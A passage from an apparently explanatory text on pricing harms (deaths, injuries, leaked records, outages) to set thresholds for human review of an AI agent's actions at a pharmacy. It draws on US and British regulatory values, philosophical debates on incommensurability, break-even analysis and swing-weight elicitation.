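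Publication bias probably raises the average VSL estimate. A wage study can easily produce a VSL of zero or less, since many safe jobs pay well. Researchers may assume such a result is an error and leave it out, but find a surprisingly high result easier to accept. The US Department of Transportation notes that papers usually report several versions of their equation, and it generally used the one that the researchers seemed to prefer. Any bias in those preferences would carry over into the official value. The department did exclude two studies, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, because it judged them implausibly high. That judgement lowered the average from $12.7 million across eleven studies to $9.1 million across nine.

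Like any price based on what people would pay, the VSL depends on income. To update it, the department uses the formula

new VSL = old VSL × (new prices / old prices) × (new real income / old real income)^ε,

where ε is the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Estimates of ε range from about 0.5 to 1.6, and the department uses 1. If real incomes grew by 10%, the VSL would rise by about 5% with an ε of 0.55 and by about 15% with an ε of 1.44. The department applies a single value to everyone regardless of income.

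The department suggested testing $5.4 million and $13.4 million as alternatives to its 2015 value of $9.6 million. Scaling that range proportionally to a value of $14.2 million gives about $8 million to $20 million. The department has no reliable way to estimate how likely the true value is to fall within that range.

### Prices for injuries

Few studies measure what people would pay to avoid injuries of different severity. The US Department of Transportation instead prices each injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life (VSL). To get the fraction, researchers estimate how many quality-adjusted life years the injury takes from the victim and divide by the number the victim would otherwise have had left. A year in perfect health counts as one quality-adjusted life year, and a year in poor health counts as less. The last column below applies the fractions to a VSL of $14.2 million.

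| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

A person with several injuries counts once, at the level of the worst one. These prices cover the loss in quality of life. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which applies the same fractions to truck and bus crashes, adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs separately.

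The pharmacy's figure of $200,000 per injury is a reasonable average if three-quarters of the injuries from wrong or late medicine are minor and the rest are moderate, since that mix averages $198,800. It is too low if some are fatal. If one victim in 100 dies, the average rises to about $339,000, of which deaths account for $142,000. At one injury per 5,000 late orders, that raises the expected injury cost of a late order from $40 to about $68.

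For a short illness, a price per quality-adjusted life year may work better than a severity class. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services' central value as $726,000 per year at a 3% discount rate. A reaction that halves a patient's quality of life for two weeks would cost about $13,900, a third of the price of a minor injury. A 7% discount rate raises the annual value to $1,205,000 and the cost of the same reaction to about $23,100, even though a two-week illness involves no distant years to discount. This happens because the method divides a fixed VSL by the discounted number of years a person has left.

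### Values in other agencies and in Britain

Kearsley gives the health department's central value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2026 as $14.1 million, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The department expects the central value to reach $15.6 million by 2035 as incomes grow, so a price list needs regular updates. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. Prices have risen by roughly 60% since 2006, which would make EPA's value about $12 million before adjusting for income growth. In January 2026, however, EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of certain air pollution rules (Arnold & Porter, *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026).

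British values are far lower. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. This includes £1,694,000 in human cost, and the rest is financial costs such as lost output and health care. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, the total is about $3.1 million, roughly a fifth of the American value. Incomes in the two countries differ far less than that, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of studies and methods.

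The gap between the American and British values is large enough to affect an approval gate. A one-in-a-million chance of death costs $14.20 at the American value and about $3.10 at the British one, so only the American figure exceeds the $4 cost of a review.

In HSE's figures, employers bear £111,200 of the cost of a fatal workplace injury, about 5% of the total, and the victim and their family bear most of the rest. A deployer that counted only its own losses might similarly leave out about 95% of the cost of a customer's death.

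### The British test of gross disproportion

British law can require an employer to take a precaution even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and may refuse the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion between them". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reprints the passage. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which an employer must reduce risks.

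With D as the largest ratio of cost to benefit that is not yet gross, an action needs a review when

c ≤ D × p × e × L,

and the review threshold becomes c / (D × e × L). A disproportion factor of ten therefore lowers the threshold tenfold. With a $4 review, a perfect reviewer and a VSL of $14.2 million, the threshold is one death in about 3.6 million actions. A factor of ten lowers it to one in about 36 million.

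The courts have never fixed the factor. HSE says its nuclear safety specialists start from figures it gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE has no formula and judges each case separately. Companies have not always been consistent either. ORR, the British rail regulator, saw room for improvement in how rail businesses weigh the costs and benefits of safety measures.

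HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. If that value is multiplied by ten, it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend up to about £93,000.

Combining the British value with the British factors changes the comparison with the United States.

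| Price of a death | Disproportion factor | One review is due above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | None | 1 in 3.6 million |
| $3.1 million | None | 1 in 0.8 million |
| $3.1 million | 2 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| $3.1 million | 10 | 1 in 7.6 million |

The British approach is stricter than the plain American one when the factor exceeds about 4.6. A deployer that copied the British price without the factor would check much less than British regulators intend.

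When a gate follows HSE's checklist, the company may count only its own costs, so the pharmacy would have to leave out the $1 for the customer's wait. The company also subtracts any ordinary savings from the cost of the precaution and applies the factor only to the safety benefits. For the account merge in the first section, a review prevents $3 of expected loss from disrupted orders and leaked records and $2 from injuries. If reviewers are scarce and the review costs $10, the $5 benefit does not justify it. A factor of 4 on the injuries alone raises the benefit to $11, which is enough to justify the review.

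A company also cannot use the calculation to argue against established good practice. If pharmacies normally have a pharmacist check every change of dose, a British pharmacy could not drop the check on the grounds that its agent made too few errors to justify the expense.

The factor makes sense as protection against optimistic estimates, since the company that pays for a precaution usually also estimates the risk. It makes less sense as a price, because if the pharmacy has already chosen a high VSL to be cautious, adding a factor counts the same caution twice. When review hours are fixed, a factor on injuries also takes checks away from other harms. The pharmacy should therefore list any factor on a separate line of the price list, so that others can see how much it adds to the price.

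### Whether age should change the price

In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 in a Federal Register notice (2026) and returned to a single value for all ages.

The case for doubling rested on surveys in which people valued reductions in children's risk of death more highly than similar reductions for adults. Children also have more years of life to lose. Most official values come from wage studies, which cannot measure the value of reducing children's risk because young children do not work.

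The commission now considers the evidence too thin. The main report behind the guidance used only four survey studies, two of them from outside the United States, sampling groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The studies covered deaths from illnesses such as cancer, not product accidents, and some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. Lisa Robinson, a co-author of the report and of a related article, had told the commission that the size of any difference was uncertain. The commission also objected that the value placed on a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday, that other agencies use one value, and that courts might strike down rules that relied on the higher figure. It worried that it would appear to be inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

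The last objection is weaker than it looks. According to the Federal Register notice, the final guidance used the doubled value for sensitivity analysis, whereas Robinson criticized an earlier draft that doubled the value in the main results. Reporting both figures would have let readers see whether the higher one changed the results. But the evidence seems too weak to support a factor of exactly two. Life expectancy alone doesn't support it either, since at a 3% discount rate, 75 years of remaining life are worth only about 1.3 times as much as a 40-year-old's remaining years.

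Counting years also lowers the price put on an older person's death. Kearsley values a year of life at $611,000 at the same discount rate, so the death of a patient with ten years left would cost about $5.2 million instead of $14.1 million. Many pharmacy customers are old, and this method would give them fewer checks. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried a lower value for people over 65, and other agencies avoided the idea after the outcry.

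A single price is the better choice for the pharmacy. Dosing errors are probably more dangerous for small children, but that difference belongs in the estimated probability of harm, for which the pharmacy can look for evidence. The pharmacy could also adopt a policy of sending every change to a child's prescription to a pharmacist, without using a price to justify it.

### Pricing a fatal error at the pharmacy

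At $14.2 million per death, a 1-in-10-million chance of death costs $1.42, less than a $4 review. A 1-in-a-million chance costs $14.20, so the review is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only half of harmful actions, which would prevent $7.10 of expected loss.

Whether a review is worth its cost can depend on who does it. Under the earlier assumptions, a customer service representative catches 10% of dangerous order changes and a pharmacist catches 80%. At a one-in-a-million risk, the representative's $4 review prevents only $1.42 of expected loss, while the pharmacist's $8.50 review prevents $11.36. The pharmacy should send the order change to the pharmacist, and if that isn't possible, it should skip the review rather than use the representative.

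Estimating the probability is much harder than choosing the VSL. The pharmacy reviews 150 order changes of the riskier kind each day, or about 55,000 a year. Even if none causes a death in a year, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 18,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would cost about $780 per action. A year without deaths is therefore almost no evidence that the risk is as low as one in a million.

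The pharmacy can estimate the risk better by splitting it into steps it can observe or look up. Suppose one change in 2,000 leads to the wrong medicine, one in five of those patients takes it, and one in 100 of those who take it dies. Multiplying the three rates gives one death per million changes. Staff can count wrong medicines within months, and a pharmacist can judge how dangerous a particular mix-up would be.

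Small risks also add up. If all 10,000 daily actions carried a 1-in-10-million chance of death, one customer would die about every 2.7 years. Each customer's own risk would be less than 2 in a million a year, so the VSL still applies. If reviewers caught half of the fatal errors, reviewing every action would cost about $80 million per death prevented.

An automated first check would be far cheaper than human review of every action. On the earlier assumptions, it costs $200 a day, flags 100 actions for review at $4 each, and catches 60% of harmful actions. If it performs equally well on fatal errors, it prevents one death per $2 million spent. A price per death that is too low to justify human review of every action can therefore still be high enough to justify another safeguard.

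### Risks that patients have not accepted

A miner who takes a dangerous job has agreed to the danger, at least to some degree, and earns more for it. A patient who orders blood pressure tablets hasn't agreed to the risk of an agent's mistake and gets nothing in return for bearing it. Many people would say that the pharmacy should therefore spend more to prevent her death than an estimate based on the miner's extra pay would support.

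Part of this argument is that wage studies underestimate what ordinary patients would pay if the people who mind danger least take the risky jobs. A higher price corrects that error. The earlier argument for using willingness to accept adds little here, because wage studies already measure how much extra pay workers accept for taking on a risk.

Official practice only partly supports a premium for lack of consent. HSE doubles the value of preventing a death when the cause is cancer, and EPA has considered a similar addition. But EPA attributes the extra willingness to pay partly to the long illness and partly to dread, neither of which is the same as a lack of consent. HSE's disproportion factors don't follow consent closely either. The factor for the public is 2 when the risk is low, which is below the maximum of 3 for workers, and reaches 10 only when the risk is high.

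A premium can also lead to more deaths. Suppose the pharmacy can afford either a check that prevents one expected death among patients or safety equipment that prevents 1.5 expected deaths among its warehouse staff. Doubling the price of a patient's death would favour the check, and expected deaths would be 0.5 higher than with the equipment. Someone who thinks a company has a stronger duty to people who never agreed to a risk may accept that result, but should be aware of the extra expected deaths.

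It seems reasonable to start from $14.2 million for everyone and add a premium only where it would change a decision that the pharmacy is prepared to defend. For a 1-in-10-million risk, a $4 review by a perfect reviewer would pay for itself only if the premium raised the price to about 2.8 times $14.2 million, or 5.6 times if the reviewer caught half of the errors.

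## Handling harms that resist a price

The pharmacy can take a price for a death from the US Department of Transportation and a price for a leaked file from court awards. Other harms have no such source for a price. For example, an agent might tell a customer's violent former partner where the customer now lives, or reveal in a public reply that someone takes HIV medicine. The pharmacy's managers may not know how to price these harms, or may think it wrong to try.

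### Three claims about priceless harms

People who say that a harm has no price may be making any of three claims:

- Incommensurability: the harm and money have no common unit, so nobody can state the harm as a sum.
- Incomparability: neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, so nobody can rank them.
- Wrongful pricing: putting a price on the harm is wrong, even if someone could work one out.

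Two outcomes can be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both, and still be comparable. A manager may have no idea how many dollars a broken leg is worth and still be certain that it is worse than a late parcel. Deciding at an approval gate also means ranking two outcomes, a small chance of harm and the loss of a few minutes of people's time, so incommensurability alone does not invalidate the review rule. Incomparability is a more serious problem because it would leave some of these decisions without an answer.

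### When neither harm seems worse

Joseph Raz defended incomparability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), although he called it incommensurability. The usual case for it is the small-improvement argument. Suppose one fault in the agent would reveal a customer's psychiatric diagnosis to her employer, and another would delay 40 routine orders by a day. The managers cannot say that either is worse. If the two were equally bad, delaying 39 orders would be better than revealing the diagnosis, because delaying 39 is better than delaying 40. But the managers can't say that delaying 39 is better than revealing the diagnosis, so the two harms are not equal. Raz treats this pattern as the mark of incomparability.

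Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options are comparable. Her argument, applied to the pharmacy, starts with a fault that delays 40,000 orders, which is clearly worse than revealing one diagnosis. Removing one late order seems too small a change to make two comparable harms incomparable. If so, the harms are still comparable when only 40 late orders remain. Since neither is worse and they are not equal, Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

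The weak point is the claim about small changes. By similar reasoning, a heap would still be a heap however many grains were taken from it one at a time. John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) suggests that the comparison is merely vague, so there is no exact number of late orders at which they become worse than the diagnosis.

The pharmacy doesn't have to settle this dispute, because each account is compatible with a range of defensible prices. Suppose the managers reject any price for a revealed diagnosis below $10,000 or above $100,000 but cannot choose within that range. If a review costs $4 and catches half of harmful actions, the threshold for review falls between a 0.008% and a 0.08% chance that the action reveals a diagnosis. Actions above 0.08% need review at any price in the range, and actions below 0.008% don't need it at any of those prices.

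Between those limits the pharmacy can choose either policy, but it should pick one price and keep to it. Suppose it reviewed exports with a 0.01% risk and let through public replies with a 0.05% risk of the same harm. Each decision fits some price in the range, but together they are wasteful, because moving the reviews to the replies would prevent five times as much harm at the same cost.

### Why pricing might be wrong

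Raz observes that many people would be indignant if offered money to spend a month away from their spouse, though they might take a job that required it. He argues that refusing to exchange a friendship for money is part of being a friend. On this view, the exchange itself is offensive. A harm price is not an offer to sell, so the objection does not apply to it, though it would if the pharmacy let an advertiser buy diagnoses at $100,000 each.

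In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson objects more broadly that people value things in different ways, including love, respect and use, and that market prices suit only some of them. Prices based on what people pay reflect their choices as consumers and leave out what they would decide as citizens after discussion. She also rejects using the pay for dangerous jobs to infer the value of a life, since a miner may take the job because he has a family to support. Her argument is a good reason for a company not to set such prices alone, but even a fair discussion would have to end with a decision about how many reviewers to hire.

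Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied reactions to trade-offs involving human life in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Some participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Others read about a director with one liver and two dying boys. When the choice was between the boy and the hospital's other needs, participants thought less of the director if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When the choice was between two boys, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two lives a tragic one.

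The experiments measure outrage at the trade-off, not whether it is wrong. The hospital's other needs included better equipment, which could also save lives, so whether the choice seems taboo depends partly on how it is described. Outrage can still be expensive. In W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), mock jurors tended to punish a car company more heavily if it had weighed costs and benefits before leaving out a safety improvement. A written price list may therefore show reasonable care under the Hand formula and still count against the pharmacy with a jury.

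### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that prices for life and health are artificial, that discounting makes future harms look trivial, and that totals hide who suffers. They also complain that analysts leave out whatever they cannot price, and so compare nearly all the costs of a rule with only some of its benefits. In a later paper with Rachel Massey, they argue that cost-benefit analysis would have opposed several protections that now look wise, including the early steps to take lead out of petrol.

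Cass Sunstein argues in *The Cost-Benefit State* (2002) that people often fear vivid risks too much and ignore duller ones, and that listing costs and benefits corrects this. A strict rule against one danger can also create another. For example, checking every order change can delay medicine. Sunstein accepts that a single figure loses information about how people value different things, so he wants analysts to report deaths and injuries alongside the total.

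In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend cost-benefit analysis as a rough procedure for estimating effects on overall well-being. Measuring effects in money does not commit anyone to the view that a life and a sum of money are valuable in the same way. Adler and Posner also allow that other moral considerations, such as rights, can override the result.

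This is a good answer to incommensurability, and it leaves room for the view that some acts are wrong at any price. It doesn't answer the complaint about omitted harms, which concerns what analysts do in practice. Robinson (2025) gives that complaint some support in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, pointing out that the analyses of many major US regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some don't quantify benefits at all.

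### What an infinite price implies

Someone who calls a harm priceless may mean that no sum is high enough. An infinite harm price L makes the review threshold c / (e × L) zero, so every action with any chance of causing the harm needs a review. If everything the agent does carries some chance of it, the pharmacy must again review all 10,000 actions, which takes 500 hours a day.

Even that would not be enough, because if the reviewer misses half of harmful actions, the remaining half of an infinite expected loss is still infinite. The pharmacy would have to refuse every action and switch the agent off. But refusing an order can also injure a customer who needs the medicine. If injuries have an infinite price too, every option has an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no way to choose between them, even when one carries a one-in-a-billion risk and another a 1-in-100 risk.

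### Forbidding an act without pricing it

Ackerman and Heinzerling can reply that they never asked for an infinite price. They favour rules such as health-based limits or a duty to use the best available technology. A rule can forbid an act without putting a price on the harm, just as a pharmacist can refuse to sell patient records without working out what they are worth.

American law has rules of this kind. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Mondaq, 2026) says the Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate air pollution without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality limits. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in June to revoke one such limit, on fine particles.

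The reply works well for acts that are wrong in themselves, but less well for accidents. The pharmacy decides to let the agent export files, and a few of them go to strangers by mistake. A rule against that risk has to set a limit on it. A limit of zero would forbid every export, and any higher limit accepts some harm in return for the benefits of exporting.

The Delaney Clause, a 1958 US law, shows what can happen when a rule allows no risk. It bans food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) mentions it as a rare statute that prohibits considering costs. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the ban reached pesticide residues with a negligible risk. EPA tried to exempt them, but a federal appeals court rejected the exemption in 1992. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues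 from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

### How US regulators treat unpriced effects

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. Under the 2003 version, agencies should price effects where possible, count those they cannot price, and describe those they cannot count. The budget office issued a revised version in November 2023. In January 2025, the White House ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) finds the reinstated version still useful but thinks it could have been improved.

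The weight given to unpriced effects was controversial in both versions. A draft of the earlier guidance told agencies not to use such effects as "trump cards", especially when the measured net benefits overwhelmingly favoured another option. In its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Center for Effective Government objected that an agency might have to show net benefits in dollars before anything else could count. Twenty years later, the economist Kenkel objected that the draft revision's treatment of unpriced effects departed from standard practice.

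Agencies can also use unpriced benefits to justify removing a rule. Such benefits are hard to challenge, whichever side relies on them, because there is no figure to dispute. Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews agencies' rules for the White House, issued a memo on speeding up deregulation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies don't have to quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom".

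Graham and Noe, who worked in the same White House office under George W. Bush, argue that courts require agencies to consider all relevant factors, including costs and benefits, unless a statute forbids it. An agency that left out a serious harm only because it had no price might therefore lose in court.

### EPA's decision to stop pricing health benefits

In its analysis for a new rule on gas turbine emissions, released on 12 January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). EPA still estimates what its rules cost industry.

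EPA says it stopped pricing the health benefits of air pollution rules because its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules*. The agency says it will keep quantifying emissions until it trusts its models enough to price the health effects. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told the Associated Press that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". The same story, published by Carrier Management, quotes EPA's reply that not pricing a health effect does not mean ignoring it.

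A single figure can make an agency seem to know more than it does. But Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could publish a range, as it has before. A range may be enough to decide. Under Biden, EPA estimated that a rule on fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. If that figure were ten times too high, the benefits would still be $7.70 per dollar. But $77 is the top of the estimate, so a fair test would start from the bottom.

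In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits of air pollution rules* (2026), the law professor Richard Revesz says that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs are in dollars. This is a prediction about officials, who can still give weight to a description of deaths and illnesses.

Software that applies a price list has no such discretion. It adds up p × e × L for each harm, so a harm with a blank entry adds nothing to the total, as if its price were zero. Viscusi's criticism is therefore more clearly right about an approval gate than about a government agency. The pharmacy should mark every unpriced harm on its list and give the software a separate rule for it.

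### Bans, quotas and limits

One such rule is an outright ban on a class of actions. Suppose a pharmacy's agent makes five exports a day that reveal psychiatric treatment, each with a 0.2% chance that a stranger opens the file. If the pharmacy bans the agent from making them, staff have to prepare them by hand, which takes ten minutes each and costs $50 a day in total. Reviewing the agent's exports instead would cost $20 a day and, if the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, cut the risk to 0.1% per export. The ban is worth the extra $30 a day only if the risk is below 0.1% when staff prepare the exports. The ban also has to cover other ways of sharing the same records, because an agent without an export tool might copy them into an email.

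A fixed quota of 100 reviews a day for actions that could reveal a diagnosis costs a predictable $400. The pharmacy doesn't need to price the harm to use this quota well, since it can review the riskiest actions first. But the number of risky actions varies from day to day. If 60 come on Monday and 300 on Tuesday, the pharmacy spends $160 on Monday reviewing 40 nearly harmless actions, and on Tuesday 200 risky ones go unchecked. The pharmacy also has to divide staff time between this quota and checks for other harms, which requires the comparison between harms that the quota was meant to avoid.

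A separate limit on expected harm responds better to changes in risk. Suppose that each day the agent sends 100 public replies that each have a 0.1% chance of revealing a diagnosis, and another 1,000 that each have a 0.01% chance. Over 30 days, it would reveal six diagnoses on average. Reviewing all the riskier replies costs $12,000 and prevents 1.5 of the six, at $8,000 each. If the limit is four a month, the pharmacy must also review 10,000 of the safer replies, which costs $40,000 and prevents another 0.5, at $80,000 per diagnosis.

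Managers who set the limit without seeing the $80,000 may choose one they would not defend. They may also choose one that reviews cannot meet, because checking every reply would still leave three revealed diagnoses a month. An action can also stay within every separate limit even when its combined risks justify a review, as with the account merge in the first section.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis uses prices but does not require anyone to choose one for the harm. The analyst works out how bad the harm would have to be to justify the cost of the precaution, and then judges whether it is worse than that. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method, with an example adapted from Sunstein, as a way to combine quantified and unquantified effects. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 also recommends it.

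For an approval gate, the break-even price is

c / (e × p).

If a review costs $4, the reviewer is perfect and the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000, the break-even cost of the harm is $4 / 0.00001, or $400,000. The pharmacy should review the action if the harm is worse than losing $400,000, and it does not need to know how much worse.

| Chance of harm | Break-even price, perfect reviewer | Break-even price, reviewer who catches half |
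|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $4 million | $8 million |

Many cases are easy to judge. A public reply that embarrasses a customer by mentioning her hay fever is not as bad as losing $400,000, so a 1-in-100,000 chance of it does not justify a review. Telling a violent former partner where a customer lives is harder to judge, but the pharmacy can start with the part of the harm that has a price. Suppose one such disclosure in 20 leads to a death. At $14.2 million per death, the expected harm from deaths alone is $710,000 per disclosure, which is above the $400,000 break-even price for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer catches only half of these disclosures, the break-even price rises to $800,000, and the customer's fear and need to move again would have to account for the remaining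 $90,000.

If an action can also cause harms that have prices, the pharmacy should subtract the priced losses a review prevents from the review's cost before calculating the break-even price. For the account merge, a review prevents $3 of expected losses from disrupted orders and leaked records, which leaves $1 of its cost. The merge has a 0.002% chance of injuring someone, and the reviewer catches half of harmful merges, so the break-even price of an injury is $100,000.

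Managers who dislike comparing a person's safety with money can instead ask how many hours of review are worth spending to prevent one harm. If each action has a 1-in-100,000 risk of harm, even a perfect reviewer has to check 100,000 actions on average to prevent one. That takes 5,000 hours of staff time, or about two and a half years of one person's work, and makes 100,000 customers wait. Anderson could still object to some ways of answering the question, but anyone who sets a policy for reviewing these actions answers it, at least implicitly.

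The break-even price depends heavily on the probability. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the price falls from $400,000 to $40,000, and a harm that seemed too small to check may justify a review. The pharmacy should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest risks it considers plausible. If the harm is worse than both break-even prices, or less bad than both, the uncertainty doesn't change the decision. When a harm is about as bad as the break-even price, reviewing the action and letting it through have nearly the same expected cost, so choosing wrongly matters less.

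## Eliciting harm weights from stakeholders

In break-even analysis, managers judge whether a harm is worse than a particular sum of money. If the pharmacy has many harms without a market or court price, it can instead ask people to compare the harms with each other and with a financial loss, then calculate prices from their answers. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that asking people for a single sum to cover a whole environmental loss makes unrealistic demands on their thinking. Comparing one part of the loss at a time should be easier.

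In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out multi-attribute utility theory, which underlies such comparisons. An attribute is one measurable aspect of an outcome, such as the number of records exposed or the hours a website is down.

### The additive formula

The simplest model adds up a score for each attribute:

total harm = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

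Here xᵢ is the amount of harm on attribute i. The function vᵢ converts that amount to a scale from 0, the best level in the attribute's range, to 1, the worst. The weight wᵢ, called a swing weight, measures how bad it is to go from the best level to the worst, compared with the same change on the other attributes.

For decisions under risk, adding up the scores requires additive independence, which means that people's preferences depend on how likely each harm is but not on which harms happen together. To test this, the pharmacy can ask its managers to compare two imaginary coin tosses. In the first, heads means that 10,000 records leak and the website is down for eight hours, and tails means that nothing goes wrong. In the second, heads means only the leak and tails means only the outage. Each harm has a 50% chance in both tosses, so additive independence holds only if the managers are indifferent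 between the two tosses.

They may well prefer the second toss. Customers use the website to read warnings and change their passwords, so a leak does more damage during an outage. Suppose the leak scores 100, the outage 60, and the two together 200. The formula gives 160, which is 40 too low. The pharmacy could list a leak during an outage as a separate harm. Keeney and Raiffa also give a formula with an interaction term that holds under a weaker condition. For two harms, it adds k × w₁v₁ × w₂v₂ to the total, and a k of 1/150 adds the missing 40 points.

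The managers might also prefer the second toss because they dislike any chance of a terrible day, even if the damage simply adds up. To rule this out, the pharmacy can ask whether an eight-hour outage would do more harm on the day of a leak than on an ordinary day. This question involves no chances, only how much worse one outcome is than another. Decision analysts call a scale built from such answers a measurable value function. It suits the review rule because the rule already multiplies each price by a probability. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, suspect that many in their field do not understand the idea well, and note that some popular textbooks never mention it.

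### Working out swing weights for the pharmacy

*SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) offers a simpler procedure that uses swing weights and treats each vᵢ as a straight line. The pharmacy first chooses attributes that do not overlap. For example, if "money lost" includes sales lost during an outage, the outage attribute should cover only the outage's other effects. The pharmacy then sets a range for each attribute: 0 to 10,000 records exposed, 0 to 8 hours of outage, and $0 to $50,000 lost.

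Next, the managers imagine a day on which all three harms are at their worst and they can undo only one. They choose the leak, so its swing scores 100. They would undo the outage next and judge it 60% as bad as the leak, so it scores 60. The financial loss scores 25.

Since $50,000 scores 25 points, one point is worth $2,000, and the other scores can be converted to money.

| Swing | Score | Value of the whole swing | Price per unit |
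|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 records exposed | 100 | $200,000 | $20 per record |
| 0 to 8 hours of outage | 60 | $120,000 | $15,000 per hour |
| $0 to $50,000 lost | 25 | $50,000 | $1 per dollar |

Before using these prices, the pharmacy should check them by asking the managers how large a financial loss, added to the outage, would be as bad as the leak. The leak scores 40 points more than the outage, so at $2,000 a point the answer should be $80,000. If the managers answer $200,000, they are valuing a point at $5,000 and need to reconsider their scores.

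The financial score deserves particular care because every price depends on it. If the managers had given it 20 points instead of 25, all the other prices would be 25% higher. The pharmacy can reduce the risk of such an error by choosing a financial loss about as bad as the worst harm on the list, so that nobody has to score the loss as a small fraction of that harm.

The assumption that cost rises in a straight line with the amount of harm also needs checking. The pharmacy can ask how many exposed records would be half as bad as 10,000. If the answer is 2,000, rather than the 5,000 a straight line implies, the first 2,000 records cost $50 each and the other 8,000 cost $12.50 each.

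The managers' prices also differ greatly from the ones calculated earlier. Based on costs and court awards, a leak of 10,000 records came to about $3.4 million, 17 times the managers' figure. Based on staff time and lost sales, an hour's outage came to $750, a twentieth of theirs. The managers may be counting something the calculation left out, such as injuries from late medicine, or they may have lived through several outages and never a large leak. The pharmacy should show them the earlier figures and ask for their prices again. If they cannot explain the difference, the calculated prices are the better choice.

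The $20 figure, like a published cost per record, is far too low for a single misdirected file, which the pharmacy priced at $1,500. If a leak cost only $20, a $4 review that catches half of harmful actions would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak were above 40%.

Edwards and Barron's SMARTER method needs only the ranking. With n attributes, the one ranked k gets a weight of

(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) / n.

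For three attributes, the weights are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. If the third swing is worth $50,000, a record costs $27.50 and an outage hour costs $15,625. These prices are close to the managers' own, partly by luck. If the pharmacy doubled the first range to 20,000 records, the ranking and the weights would stay the same, so the price per record would halve. Ranks may be good enough for choosing between a few options, but they are a poor basis for setting prices.

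### Biases in the answers

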